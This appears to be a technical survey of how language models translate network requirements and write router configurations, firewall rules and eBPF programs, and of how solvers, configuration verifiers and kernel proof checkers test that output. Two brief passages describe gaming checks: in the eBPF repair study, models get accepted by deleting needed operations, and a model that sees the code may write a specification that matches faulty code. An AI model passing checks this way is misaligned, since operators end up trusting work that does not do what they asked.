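One study measured how common overlaps are in two real networks. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of 237 access lists contained at least one pair of rules that match the same packet but treat it differently. Of those 69 lists, 48 had more than 20 overlapping pairs, and one had over 100. Of the network's 800 routing policies, 140 had overlaps, although this count includes rules that take the same action.

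On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists had rules that overlapped and conflicted. The share falls to 18.6% after excluding pairs in which one rule is a narrower case of the other, a common way to write an exception. Only 2 of the campus's 169 routing policies had overlaps. These figures show that rule order matters in many existing access lists, but they don't measure how often a new request doesn't specify the order.

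Mondal and colleagues call Clarify a toy demonstration. The prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list, so it couldn't produce the middle position in the example above. In a test on a small synthetic network with three routers to configure, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt. Clarify still needed 17 answers from the user to place the rules, so better models would not remove the need to ask the user.

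### How well models translate requirements

In *NetConfEval*, Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements of how well models translate network requirements from English into a formal version. They generated 3,200 formal requirements for a network of 33 routers, turned them into English with fixed templates, and asked models to translate them back. For example, the formal version of "Traffic from s1 to h1 should travel across s2" is an entry in a waypoint table that lists s2 for the pair (s1, h1). GPT-4-Turbo translated batches of 20 simple requirements with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell in much larger batches, where the models' answers were often cut off.

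On translation tasks from the same benchmark, the best small local model that Masood and Nofal tested scored 74.0%, compared with 99.2% for GPT-5.5. Translating template sentences is therefore nearly solved for frontier models. But the templates leave little room for ambiguity, whereas real requests often omit values or use another vendor's terms.

Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, wrote or selected 198 requests at six levels of ambiguity. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to turn such requests into commands for a Juniper switch. It produced exactly the expected command 20% of the time. Supplying the missing values, such as a user name, raised this only to 21%, while supplying the general form of the command raised it to 67%, so the model's main difficulty was finding the right command. The scoring is strict because it counts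 an equivalent command in different words as wrong. A frontier model would probably do better.

However, looser scores can hide serious errors. Alsamarneh and Alhussein give the example of two commands, one limiting a switch port to 10 devices and the other to 1. The commands differ by one character but score 0.933 out of 1 on a common measure of word overlap.

In the same experiment, a model's translation was more likely to be wrong when repeated attempts at a request produced different commands. The model tended to be uncertain about values when the request left them out, and about command keywords when the description was vague. A system could use these patterns to decide what to ask the operator. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as when all six models in the Astrogator study chose the same unintended reading of "copy".

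Requirements about the order of events need a richer language. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that over 90% of the formulas LLMs write in it are syntactically valid, but a valid formula can still express the wrong requirement, since readings A, B and C are all well formed. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and transitions. Models specialised in programming did consistently worse than general ones, which the paper attributes to patterns learned from ordinary programming languages.

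Another risk is that a model that sees the code while writing the specification will describe what the code does rather than what the operator intended. Given the faulty `pick_queue`, it could write "the result lies between −7 and 7", and a verifier would accept the function. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) proposes a method called RULER, in which the model works out the expected conditions from the English requirement before it sees the code and the verifier's feedback. Because a proof should fail when the code is wrong, RULER can also stop with a specification that the code fails, if a second LLM call judges that the specification matches the requirement.

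### Unstated and conflicting requirements

An operator who asks to block guests also expects the office network to keep working, but rarely says so. Specifications and tests derived only from the request will leave this expectation out. This includes the tests of Liu and colleagues, who had an LLM split each stated intention into parts and write one test for each part.

Clarify closes part of this gap by requiring the updated list to handle every packet or route either as before or as the new rule specifies. In the example above, the new rule can't affect an office computer because it matches only guest addresses. But the guarantee covers only one list on one router, and changing a routing policy can shift traffic elsewhere in the network. Astrogator permits additional changes and reports them, which suits tasks where the program must do things the user didn't think to mention.

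Operators can also keep a list of standing policies and check each new request against it. In NetConfEval, GPT-4 found almost every direct contradiction, such as a requirement that s1 can reach h2 and another that it cannot. But when one requirement sent traffic from s1 to h2 through s2 and another prevented s2 from reaching h2, GPT-4 usually translated both without reporting the conflict. Wang and colleagues suggest passing the translated requirements to an SMT solver to check whether any network could satisfy them all. The solver would find this conflict if it were given the rule that traffic passing through s2 on its way to h2 requires s2 to reach h2.

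Other conflicts depend on facts about the particular network. If a standing policy blocks the group "dorms" and a new request allows a certain computer, the two conflict only if that computer is in the dorms. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested models on a synthetic benchmark of 2,224 samples that includes conflicts of this kind. Fine-tuned models missed 35–48% of the violations, mainly because they couldn't reliably retrieve the relevant facts about groups and connections.

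NetInspector gives an LLM tools to look up group members, paths, link capacities and existing rules, and requires it to do at least one lookup before giving a verdict. This reduced the rate of missed violations by over 30%. The verdict still comes from the LLM, so it is not a proof.

Some of the benchmark's conflicts are also debatable. In one example, a group has a guaranteed minimum of 40 Mbps and a maximum of 60 Mbps on a link that carries 50. Zhang and colleagues count this as a conflict, but the link can meet the guarantee, and traffic would never reach the maximum. Likewise, the permitted computer in the dorms may be a mistake or a deliberate exception. A solver can show that two requirements clash, but the operator has to decide which takes priority.

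### Whether users can judge the formal text

Each of these approaches eventually needs a person to approve its output. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), interpreting formal specifications takes training and experience, which many operators lack. There is little evidence on how often people notice that a specification is wrong. In the user study in *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference versions. They rated quality rather than searching for planted errors, so similar ratings could mean that the specifications were equally good or that the students couldn't tell them apart.

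Concrete examples are probably easier to judge than formulas. An operator who can't read the formulas may still know whether a card terminal should be able to answer a payment server. An SMT solver can produce such examples by searching for a packet that two readings of the requirement treat differently. If no such packet exists, the readings are equivalent and the operator doesn't need to choose between them. The solver can compare only readings that a person or model has already proposed. If every proposed reading assumes that "guest" means a device on the guest Wi-Fi, comparing them won't reveal that the operator also meant visitors who plug into a meeting-room socket.

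## Checking router configurations and firewall rules

Once an operator has approved a formal requirement, a verifier can check it against the routers' current forwarding tables (data-plane verification) or against the configurations that produce those tables (control-plane verification). Control-plane verification can also check whether the requirement still holds after a link fails or a neighbouring network announces new routes.

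The results can differ, for example, in a network where three routers, A, B and C, form a triangle. Guest devices, with addresses 10.20.x.x, connect to A, and payment servers, with addresses 10.50.1.x, connect to C. The links A–B and B–C each have a weight of 1, the slow backup link A–C has a weight of 5, and every router picks the route with the lowest total weight. No guest packet may reach a payment server. A language model has put an access list on B that drops such packets, because they normally pass through B.

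### Following sets of packets

With all links working, A's cheapest route to the payment servers goes through B, and the routers treat packets to those servers as follows:

| Router | Packets to 10.50.1.x |
|---|---|
| A | Forward to B |
| B | Drop if the source is 10.20.x.x, otherwise forward to C |
| C | Deliver |

A data-plane verifier starts with the set of all packets that guests could send. A's table splits this set by destination and sends the packets addressed to 10.50.1.x to B. B's access list removes every packet with a guest source. All of these packets have one, so none reach C and the requirement holds. This one pass covers about 17 million pairs of source and destination addresses, with every port and protocol. If the access list covered only the guest addresses up to 10.20.127.255, half of the packets sent to B would reach C, and the verifier could report a packet from 10.20.200.1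 as a counterexample.

This analysis is manageable because packets on different paths don't affect each other's routes. Gupta reports in *Formal Verification of Distributed Network Control Planes* that operators routinely apply it in data centres with about 10,000 routers. But the result holds only for the tables the verifier was given.

### Solving for the failure that breaks the requirement

A control-plane verifier can treat the state of each link as an unknown. Let `ab`, `bc` and `ac` be true when the corresponding link works, and let `a` and `b` be the metric of the best route from A and B to the payment servers. A metric of 16 means there is no route, and any sum above 16 counts as 16.

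```
A's route through B:    aB = b + 1 if ab, otherwise 16
A's direct route:       aC = 5     if ac, otherwise 16
B's direct route:       bC = 1     if bc, otherwise 16
B's route through A:    bA = a + 1 if ab, otherwise 16

Route choice:           a = min(aB, aC)  and  b = min(bC, bA)
Failures:               at most one of ab, bc, ac is false
Requirement violated:   aC < 16  and  aC < aB
```

The last line is true when A sends packets straight to C, so that they never meet the access list on B. Given all these lines, an SMT solver could return:

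```
sat
ab = false    bc = true    ac = true
a = 5         b = 1
```

The link A–B has failed, A has switched to the backup link, and guests can reach the payment servers. If the user excludes this case and runs the solver again, the solver finds that a failure of B–C has the same effect. Excluding both cases gives `unsat`, so no other single failure breaks the requirement. Moving the access list to C, which all traffic to the servers must cross, makes the requirement hold for any number of failures.

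These formulas describe stable states, in which no router would change its choice given what its neighbours offer, instead of simulating the messages between routers. According to Gupta, this was a central design choice in Minesweeper, a verifier that Beckett, Gupta, Mahajan and Walker published in 2017. A user describes a protocol by specifying a route's attributes, a rule for preferring one route to another, and a transfer function for how a route changes as it crosses a link. In the example, the attribute is the cost, routers prefer the lower cost, and the transfer function adds the link's cost. For BGP, the attributes include the address range, local preference and path length, and the transfer function includes the configuration's filters.

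Minesweeper considers only stable states, so it can't detect a problem that lasts only while the routers are exchanging updates. It also doesn't check that the network settles. Some BGP policies have no stable state, so the solver can't find one that violates the requirement. The verifier would then accept a vacuous proof, which establishes nothing about the intended behaviour. Asking the solver for any stable state, without the line that asserts a violation, catches the simplest case.

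Minesweeper checked 152 existing networks with up to 23,000 lines of configuration each and found 67 violations of a requirement that management interfaces be reachable. It also found 29 cases in which routers meant to be equivalent differed, for instance because an access list lacked an entry, and 24 places inside a network where packets would be dropped. None of the networks lost reachability after a single failure. Each check took less than 1.5 seconds.

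To make larger networks easier to check, Bonsai, a tool from the same group, merges routers that play the same role, which cuts the number of routers by a factor of 5 to 7. Merging preserves reachability but not fault tolerance, because combining two parallel routers hides the fact that one can replace the other.

ACORN, another tool from the group, models each router as free to pick any route that its policy permits, not only the best one. The route a router really picks is always among these, so a requirement that holds for all of them also holds in the network. But ACORN can raise a false alarm when a requirement fails only for routes that the network wouldn't use. It would do so in the triangle, because its model allows A to pick the direct route even with all links working. This approximation helps ACORN check large networks, and it proved reachability of one destination in a synthetic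 data centre with 36,980 routers in 40 minutes. Its coarsest version proved reachability in six of ten networks with realistic connections between providers.

Checking each router separately would help too, but *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) shows that doing this naively with stable states is unsound. Two routers could each pass the check by assuming that the other has a route, even though neither does. Specifying when each route must arrive prevents this circular reasoning.

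Many AI systems use Batfish as their checker. It derives the forwarding tables before it checks anything, as Brown, Fogel and colleagues explain in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (2023). Each run therefore covers every packet, but only one set of link states and outside route announcements. Batfish would pass the faulty triangle unless someone also ran it with A–B or B–C down.

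### Putting a verifier behind the model

*What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to combine generation with checking. GPT-4 alone produced promising drafts with serious errors in syntax, topology and meaning. In the combined system, verifiers checked each draft and returned feedback on the specific error, and GPT-4 tried again. A person stepped in when this failed. Translating a Cisco configuration for a Juniper router took one human prompt for every ten automatic ones. Configuring several routers to stop the network carrying traffic between two outside networks took one for every six. Both tasks ended with verified configurations.

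At first, few systems verified configurations before deployment. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* compares nine earlier systems and reports that only one, the 2023 work with GPT-4, did so.

How much a checker helps depends on what it checks. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) describes a system that checks the syntax of a model's output in YANG, a language for describing network settings. Only a third of the outputs were well formed at first, and feedback from the checker fixed 87.5% of the faulty ones within five rounds. But when this was the only checker, none of the final configurations did what the user wanted, because the model made up details of the network.

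Giving the model the relevant parts of the existing configuration raised accuracy to 46%, and describing those parts in plain English raised it to 77%. These percentages suggest only about a dozen test cases, so the gap between them is uncertain. The zero result is more informative because a syntax checker can't detect when a well-formed configuration names the wrong router.

Writing a single rule is easier than making changes that affect the whole network. In Clarify's small test of single rules, GPT-4 made no errors for the feedback loop to correct, whereas GPT-5.2 scored low on configuration repairs. A loop for network-wide changes needs a checker that covers the whole network and reports which router and which traffic are affected, so that the model can act on the result.

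### Firewall rules written during an attack

Firewall rules that respond to an attack leave little time for human review. Samdaliri and Yao, in *PACE*, describe a system in which an LLM receives a report of suspicious traffic and proposes a rule, such as dropping packets to port 22 of one address. A Python program first rejects rules that use wildcards, interfere with essential services or management addresses, or conflict with existing blocks on malicious networks. It then checks five invariants:

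- No rule blocks an essential service.
- No two rules conflict.
- Every packet gets exactly one decision.
- Chains of rules that depend on one another have a limited length and no cycles.
- A previously verified set of rules is available to return to.

If a rule fails, the program sends the LLM the violated invariant and advice on how to correct it, such as giving two conflicting rules different priorities. ChatGPT-5 wrote 1,000 rules for the evaluation, and 963 passed without this feedback. The initial check rejected 23, and another 14 had dependency chains that were too long. The prototype doesn't yet install rules in the kernel.

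A rule can pass all of these checks without stopping the attack, for example because it blocks the wrong outside address. The invariants limit the damage a bad rule can do, but the LLM or a person must still evaluate whether the rule is useful.

Samdaliri and Yao also give a theorem by which separately verified sets of rules remain safe when combined, so that an update wouldn't require checking the full set again. The theorem assumes that conflicts are transitive, meaning that if rule 1 conflicts with rule 2, and rule 2 with rule 3, then rule 1 conflicts with rule 3. This doesn't hold for real firewall rules. If rules 1 and 3 allow a connection that rule 2 drops, both conflict with rule 2 but not with each other. Two rules that each pass alone can therefore contradict each other, so the verifier still has to compare every new rule with the existing ones.

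### Restricting the output token by token

*Just-in-Time Logic Enforcement* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2025) uses an SMT solver to restrict a language model's output as the model produces it, rather than rejecting finished output and leaving the model to try again. In the paper's system, LeJIT, each token is a single character. Before the model writes each one, the solver rules out every character that would make a valid output impossible.

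In one example, the model has to estimate how much traffic arrived in each of five short intervals. The total must be 100, and no interval can exceed 60. Because the network reported congestion, at least one interval must reach 30. Without these rules enforced, the model writes 20, 15, 25, 70 and 8. The fourth value exceeds 60, and the total is 138.

LeJIT leaves the first three values unchanged because a valid answer is still possible after them. They add up to 60, so the last two must add up to 40, and one of those must be at least 30. The fourth value must therefore be between 0 and 10 or between 30 and 40. If the model starts it with a 2, the solver blocks a second digit, since 20 to 29 are invalid. In the example, the model generates 39, which leaves 1 as the only possible last value.

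The output always satisfies the rules, but the rules may be wrong or incomplete. Hè and Apostolaki used 716 rules that another program had extracted from the training data. With these rules, GPT-2, a small, old language model, performed about as well as systems built for the task.

The LeJIT experiments used data-centre measurements, not router configurations. Simple rules, such as allowing only addresses that appear in the request, would carry over easily. Reachability would be much harder to enforce this way, because at every token the solver would have to determine whether the configuration could still be completed with the right routes across the whole network.

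### What each line has to do

A configuration can pass verification even if its rules are broader than necessary. Suppose a network must not announce any address range within 10.0.0.0/16 to other networks. A filter that blocks 10.0.0.0/16 meets this requirement. A filter that blocks 10.0.0.0/8 also meets it, but that range is 256 times as large, so the filter suppresses legitimate routes too.

*Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecLens, a tool for making such differences visible. For each line or field in a verified configuration, it computes a condition that is enough to preserve the requirement if everything else stays the same. For the filter's address range, the condition is that it contain all of 10.0.0.0/16. An operator can then see that a model's choice of 10.0.0.0/8 was broader than the request.

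SpecLens starts by simulating the network to find its stable routes. For each router, it records the routes its neighbours offer and the choice it makes. It then replaces one field with an unknown, writes that router's part of the configuration as a formula, and requires the router to make the same choice as before. An SMT solver simplifies the formula until only a condition on the field remains. The condition is empty if every value of the field leads to the same choice.

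Treating routers separately keeps the computation manageable. The computation took 10 minutes for the configuration of Internet2, a real network, and 25 minutes for synthetic data centres with up to 1,280 routers. Only about 2% of the places in Internet2's configuration mattered for a given destination, so a reviewer checking that destination can skip most of the configuration.

The conditions are sound, because an edit that meets its condition preserves the simulated routes and therefore the requirement. They are not complete, because an edit that violates its condition may still be harmless, since traffic might reach its destination by another path. Each condition also applies to only one edit at a time. If two lines both accept 10.1.0.0/16, either can change freely while the other stays, but changing both may leave the range without a match. SpecLens computes a joint condition for such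 cases.

Because the analysis uses only one set of stable routes, a line that matters only after a link failure can appear unconstrained. In the triangle, the access list on C would look unnecessary as long as B also had one and all links worked. A tool that deletes unneeded lines would then remove C's list, which is the only protection if the A–B link fails.

In a study with 15 professional operators and 8 graduate students, participants were 52% more accurate and 23% faster with these conditions. One operator instead asked an AI assistant to explain a line. The assistant described the line correctly but missed another part of the network that depended on it, and the operator approved an unsafe change.

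### What large operators run

The most detailed account of verification in production comes from Alibaba, which began building its verifier, Hoyan, in 2017 and deployed it in 2018. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu et al., 2020) describes the deployment as the first reported large-scale use of configuration verification on a global network.

*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hoyan works now. An engineer submits a planned change, typically a few hundred to a few thousand lines of commands. Hoyan applies the commands to a stored model of the network, simulates the resulting routes and traffic, and compares them with the stated intention, such as moving all traffic from one path to another or keeping every link from becoming overloaded. If the result differs, Hoyan shows the engineer specific routes or paths that went wrong.

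By December 2024, the network had more than 2,000 routers, millions of address ranges and billions of traffic flows. The older version of Hoyan, which ran on one server, took more than 30 minutes to simulate all the address ranges. The current version spreads the work over many servers and is about five times faster.

Alibaba's verifier, Hoyan, handles on the order of 100 requests a week and prevents on the order of 10 incidents a year. Misconfiguration once caused 56% of the network's incidents and now causes 5%. These are Alibaba's own figures, and other improvements may have contributed, but a fall this large is hard to explain if the verifier caught few real errors. Its simulation uses routes and traffic recorded from the live network, so it doesn't cover every announcement an outside network could make, whereas an SMT encoding can.

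Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* that Google tried and failed to apply Batfish to a global multi-vendor network between 2017 and 2021. When the researchers gave Batfish 1,500 production configurations in 2025, it could not fully parse any of them because they used features it doesn't support. Hoyan's advantage is probably that Alibaba develops it for one network and can add support for whatever features that network uses.

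Large networks remain an obstacle for both kinds of tool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *S2* that even recent verifiers can't handle networks with more than 10,000 switches or a billion routes, which are common among large providers. Their verifier, S2, distributes the work as Hoyan does.

### Whether to trust a model of the network

Control-plane verification is limited mainly by the accuracy of the network model. A model can follow the standards and still be wrong, because router software sometimes departs from them. For example, in large networks, routers called route reflectors pass routes on to other routers in the same network. If two such routes tie on all earlier criteria, the standard requires comparing the routers where they originated before the number of reflector groups they passed through. *Self-evolving network verifiers* points out that FRR, a widely used open-source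 router program, makes these comparisons in the opposite order, so a model that follows the standard can choose a different route from the real router.

Other errors come from how a tool reads configurations. Krentsel and colleagues connected three Arista routers in a line and compared Batfish's prediction with the behaviour of Arista's software. Batfish predicted that packets from the second router to the first would be lost, but Arista's software delivered them. Batfish had ignored an interface's address because it came before the line that switched the interface to routing, an order that Arista's software accepts. This mistake produced a false alarm, but the same kind of mistake could also hide a fault, for instance if Batfish ignored a line that opens an unwanted path.

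In a survey of 30 network engineers, about two thirds had heard of network verification but only 30% had tried it. Among those familiar with the tools, 74% named missing support for their protocols or features as one of the biggest barriers. Krentsel and colleagues also count more than 800 issues that users reported over seven years with Batfish's model and parsing. They attribute these issues to the difficulty of the task rather than to Batfish's developers.

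One proposal is to drop the control-plane model. Router vendors now offer their software in containers, so an operator can load the planned configurations into virtual routers, let them exchange routes, and extract the forwarding tables. Batfish then checks how those tables would handle every possible packet, as in ordinary data-plane verification. A virtual copy of a 30-router part of Google's network took 12 to 17 minutes to start. With production configurations and millions of recorded routes from each BGP neighbour, the routers then settled on stable routes in about 3 minutes. A cluster of 17 machines could run 1,000 virtual routers.

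This approach also shows how products from different vendors interact, which a single reference model can't do. In Google's network, one vendor's routers once sent an unusual but valid BGP announcement that crashed another vendor's routing software and caused a partial outage.

*Self-evolving network verifiers* replies that one set of forwarding tables doesn't show what would happen under other link failures or announcements, and that there are usually far too many of these to emulate each one. It proposes keeping the model and having AI agents correct it by comparing it with emulated routers. Krentsel and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of failures and that a single run shows only one possible order of messages.

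How much this matters depends on the requirement. Four emulations, one with all links working and one for each single failure, are enough to find the fault in the triangle. For the 40-link network discussed earlier, the 821 combinations of at most two failures would take about 41 hours at 3 minutes each, or less than an hour on 50 copies. Emulation that needs fewer resources can cover more combinations. In *REAL*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) run unmodified router software using computing resources closer to those of simulation, and report using 8.3 times less memory. But even with savings of this size, emulating all 10¹² combinations of link failures is infeasible, so a requirement that must hold in all of them still needs a model.

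Emulation can also test the model's predictions. A solver's counterexample specifies the failures and route announcements that trigger a fault, so one emulation usually shows whether the fault is real. Model errors that make the solver accept a faulty configuration are harder to find because they produce no counterexample to emulate. Alibaba looks for these errors by comparing Hoyan's simulated routes and traffic with the live network every day. The comparisons have found 16 previously unknown differences in how vendors' routers behave.

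Even an exact model needs correct inputs. Krentsel, Mohdipalli and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of major outages in wide-area networks run by SDN controllers and traced more than a third to incorrect controller inputs. A verifier that assumes those inputs are correct can prove that the controller responds correctly to them and still miss the cause of the outage.

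## Checking packet programs before they run in the kernel

Unlike a router configuration, an eBPF program runs inside the kernel, where one bad write can crash the machine. When Linux loads the program, it checks that the program is safe for the kernel, but not that it handles network traffic correctly.

### What the kernel proves

The verifier accepts a program only if it can show that the program stays within the memory it may use, has no unbounded loops and terminates on every input. According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), eBPF also aims to ensure that a program reads data as the right type, releases any locks it takes and does not overflow the kernel's small stack. These rules target programming errors rather than attacks, since privileged users load the programs.

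The verifier starts at the first instruction and follows the possible paths, updating a description of each register as it goes. An example in the kernel's *eBPF verifier* documentation corresponds to the Ethernet header check shown at the start of this reference:

```
r5 = r3                   r3 points to the start of the packet
r5 += 14                  r5 points 14 bytes further on
if r5 > r4 goto drop      r4 points to the end of the packet
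r0 = *(u16 *)(r3 + 12)    read bytes 12 and 13
```

At first, the verifier records that the program may read 0 bytes through `r3`. The comparison splits the analysis into two paths. On the path that does not jump, the packet must hold at least 14 bytes, so the verifier raises the readable range to 14 and allows the last instruction. Without the comparison, the range stays at 0 and the verifier rejects the read.

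The verifier treats numbers in a similar way. A byte read from a packet lies between 0 and 255. Multiplying it by 14 gives a number between 0 and 3,570 whose last bit is 0, because 14 is even. A test such as `x > 8` raises the minimum to 9 on the path where it is true and lowers the maximum to 8 on the path where it is false.

Ten branches in a row can produce 1,024 paths, so the verifier skips paths that earlier checks already cover. If it has shown that the program is safe from a given point onward for any `x` from 0 to 100, it stops checking a later path that reaches the same point with `x` between 3 and 7 and is otherwise the same. It also rejects the program if it processes a million instructions without finishing.

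### A safe program that the verifier rejects

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a correct program that fails this check. The program writes two stack traces, which are records of the function calls in progress, one after the other into an 800-byte buffer:

```
n = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf, 800, ...);
if (n < 0) return 0;
m = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buf + n, 800 - n, ...);
```

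The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number it wrote, or a negative error code. The second call may use only the space that is left, so it can never go past byte 800. If the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and can take up to 500.

| | Actual value | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the second write | *n* | 0 to 800 |
| Maximum length | 800 − *n* | 0 to 800 |
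| Furthest end | Always 800 | 0 to 1,600 |

The verifier adds the two intervals and rejects the program because 1,600 is more than 800. Each interval is correct, but together they do not show that a later start means a shorter write. An analysis that tracks relations between registers would accept the program. Cai and colleagues consider such analyses impractical inside the kernel because they take too long and need much more code.

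A packet program that copies a variable-length header and then as much of the payload as fits would have the same problem. Jia and colleagues found 72 commits in three popular eBPF projects in which developers had changed a safe program only to get it past the verifier. In 27 of them, the developers split or simplified a program because it had exceeded one of the verifier's complexity limits. BMC, a cache that answers requests inside the kernel, had to use seven programs when two would otherwise have been enough.

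The verifier can also reject a program because of code that never runs. Suppose the known bits of a register show that its value is a multiple of 4, while its interval is 9 to 11. No number satisfies both, so the program can never take that path. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe programs that the standard verifier rejects because it keeps analysing such paths. The paper also presents a fast check that detects the contradiction. With the check, the verifier accepted all five programs and gave the same verdicts as before on 5,563 other test configurations.

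### How AI-written programs fare

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used the kernel's verifier to check congestion control programs written by a language model. In the paper's system, PolicySmith, people write a kernel module that collects measurements such as the round-trip time. The model writes only the function that computes the new congestion window, which runs as an eBPF program.

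Of 100 generated programs, 63 passed the verifier on the first attempt and 19 more passed after the model received the error message. The most common mistakes were floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel forbids, and division without a check for zero. When the researchers had a model write policies for a cache simulator, 92% compiled on the first attempt. The kernel's unusual rules probably explain much of the difference.

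The verifier's error messages are often less helpful than these figures suggest. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from developer forums, bug reports and the kernel's own tests. In 191 cases the source code contained a mistake. In the other 44 it was correct, and the compiler, the environment or the verifier was at fault. Ten of the 12 kinds of mistake were specific to eBPF, so general programming knowledge would not be enough to fix them.

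In one case, a program computes the address of a UDP header behind either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header, checks that the header fits in the packet, and reads the port number. After compilation, the register that should hold the packet pointer contains a plain number on one path to the read. The verifier reports `R5 invalid mem access 'scalar'` for the read, but fixing the error requires knowing where the register stopped holding a pointer. Messages of this form appeared in 28 of the rejections and had nine different causes.

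Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for the point where the verifier lost a fact it later needed. They gave three models 75 faulty programs to repair, with either the raw log or bpfix's report. A repair counted only if the kernel accepted it and it passed separate tests of its behaviour and meaning.

| Model | Correct repairs, raw log | Accepted by the kernel but wrong, raw log | Correct repairs, bpfix | Accepted by the kernel but wrong, bpfix |
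|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 31 | 38 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 36 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Given the raw log, the models repaired 0% to 37% of the programs in one attempt. The better diagnosis added 11 to 21 percentage points. But with the raw log, more than half of the repairs the verifier accepted from GLM 5.2 were wrong. A model can satisfy the verifier by removing the operation that caused the rejection, even if the program needs it. A counterexample-guided loop that stopped at the first accepted program would have kept all 36 of these wrong repairs.

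The repair study included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents built on these companies' models by having them translate 51 eBPF programs from C into Rust. The agents could compile and revise their translations, and the kernel accepted between 71% and 96% of them, depending on the model. Translation is a different task from repair, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, but the *HEIMDALL* results suggest that kernel acceptance is no longer a major obstacle for stronger models.

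### Letting a solver supply the proof

An SMT solver could easily show that the two stack traces fit in the buffer, but running one in the kernel would add hundreds of thousands of lines of code to the trusted base. Proof-carrying code avoids this by having an untrusted program outside the kernel find the proof and a much smaller program inside the kernel check it.

Sun (2025), in the patch series *bpf*, proposed such a mechanism for Linux, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). It starts only when the ordinary analysis gets stuck:

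1. The verifier collects the instructions that affect the failed check.
2. It builds a formula that is true only if the program can reach this point and break the safety rule.
3. The solver cvc5, running outside the kernel, shows that no values make the formula true and returns a proof.
4. The kernel checks each step of the proof and then continues the analysis with what it has learned.

For the 800-byte buffer, the formula is, in simplified form:

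```
0 <= n <= 800   and   n + (800 - n) > 800
```

The two *n*s cancel, which leaves 800 > 800. This is false, so no value of *n* can make the second write overrun the buffer. The full proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only show that the conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers leave *n* unchanged.

The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, while Sun says the checker has about 5,000. If a fault in the solver produces an invalid proof, a correct checker rejects it. With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The largest proofs, at about 8 MB, took around three seconds to check.

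In another design, by Cai and Nagarakatte, the compiler produces the proofs in advance and stores them in the program file, so loading doesn't have to wait for a solver. In *VEP* (2025), programmers annotate their C code, a verifier outside the kernel uses the annotations, and a small checker examines the resulting bytecode. A project presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) is developing a restricted proof language just for eBPF, rather than using general-purpose proofs.

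### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

All of these designs depend on the checker. When Cai and colleagues tried to prove BCF's checker correct, they found 13 bugs. The checker accepted some kinds of proof step without examining them, applied some invalid mathematical rules, left out necessary checks, and in places used memory incorrectly. The unexamined kinds of step made up 7.2% of all steps in the proofs from BCF's evaluation, and one appears in the 33-step proof above.

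One of the invalid rules simplifies comparisons between products. Under this rule, whether *y* · *a* is less than *x* · *a* depends only on whether *y* is less than *x* and whether *a* is positive, negative or zero. This is correct for ordinary integers, but a signed 8-bit number can only hold values from −128 to 127, so 64 · 2 wraps around to −128. With *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the comparison is true on the processor, because −128 is less than 0, but false under the rule. The rule therefore equates a true statement with a false one, which makes it possible to prove anything.

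Cai and colleagues used this rule to forge a 13-step proof that BCF's checker accepts for any formula, and showed that a kernel with this checker accepts forged proofs. On 1,588 program files, mostly from real projects, BCF's checker and a corrected one gave the same verdicts, so there is no sign that the bugs had let in unsafe programs by accident. Sun's patches limit the risk of deliberate forgery by enabling the mechanism only for privileged users.

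The corrected checker is Keel. Its developers first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that every conclusion it derives follows from the formula under examination. If the last conclusion is "false", the formula can't be true for any values, so the safety rule holds. They then wrote a version in C, about 6,600 lines long, and proved three things about it:

- It accepts a proof only if the Lean version does.
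- It never performs an operation that C leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it allocates.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input, so nobody can stall the kernel with a small but malicious proof.

The proof that connects the C code to the Lean version takes 52,398 lines. Later additions can be much smaller, because Keel stores its 164 simplification rules as data and each needs only its own proof. When the developers added 13 rules, the median was 35 lines per rule. A failed proof exposed the bad multiplication rule. Keel's version of the rule requires enough bits to hold the full product.

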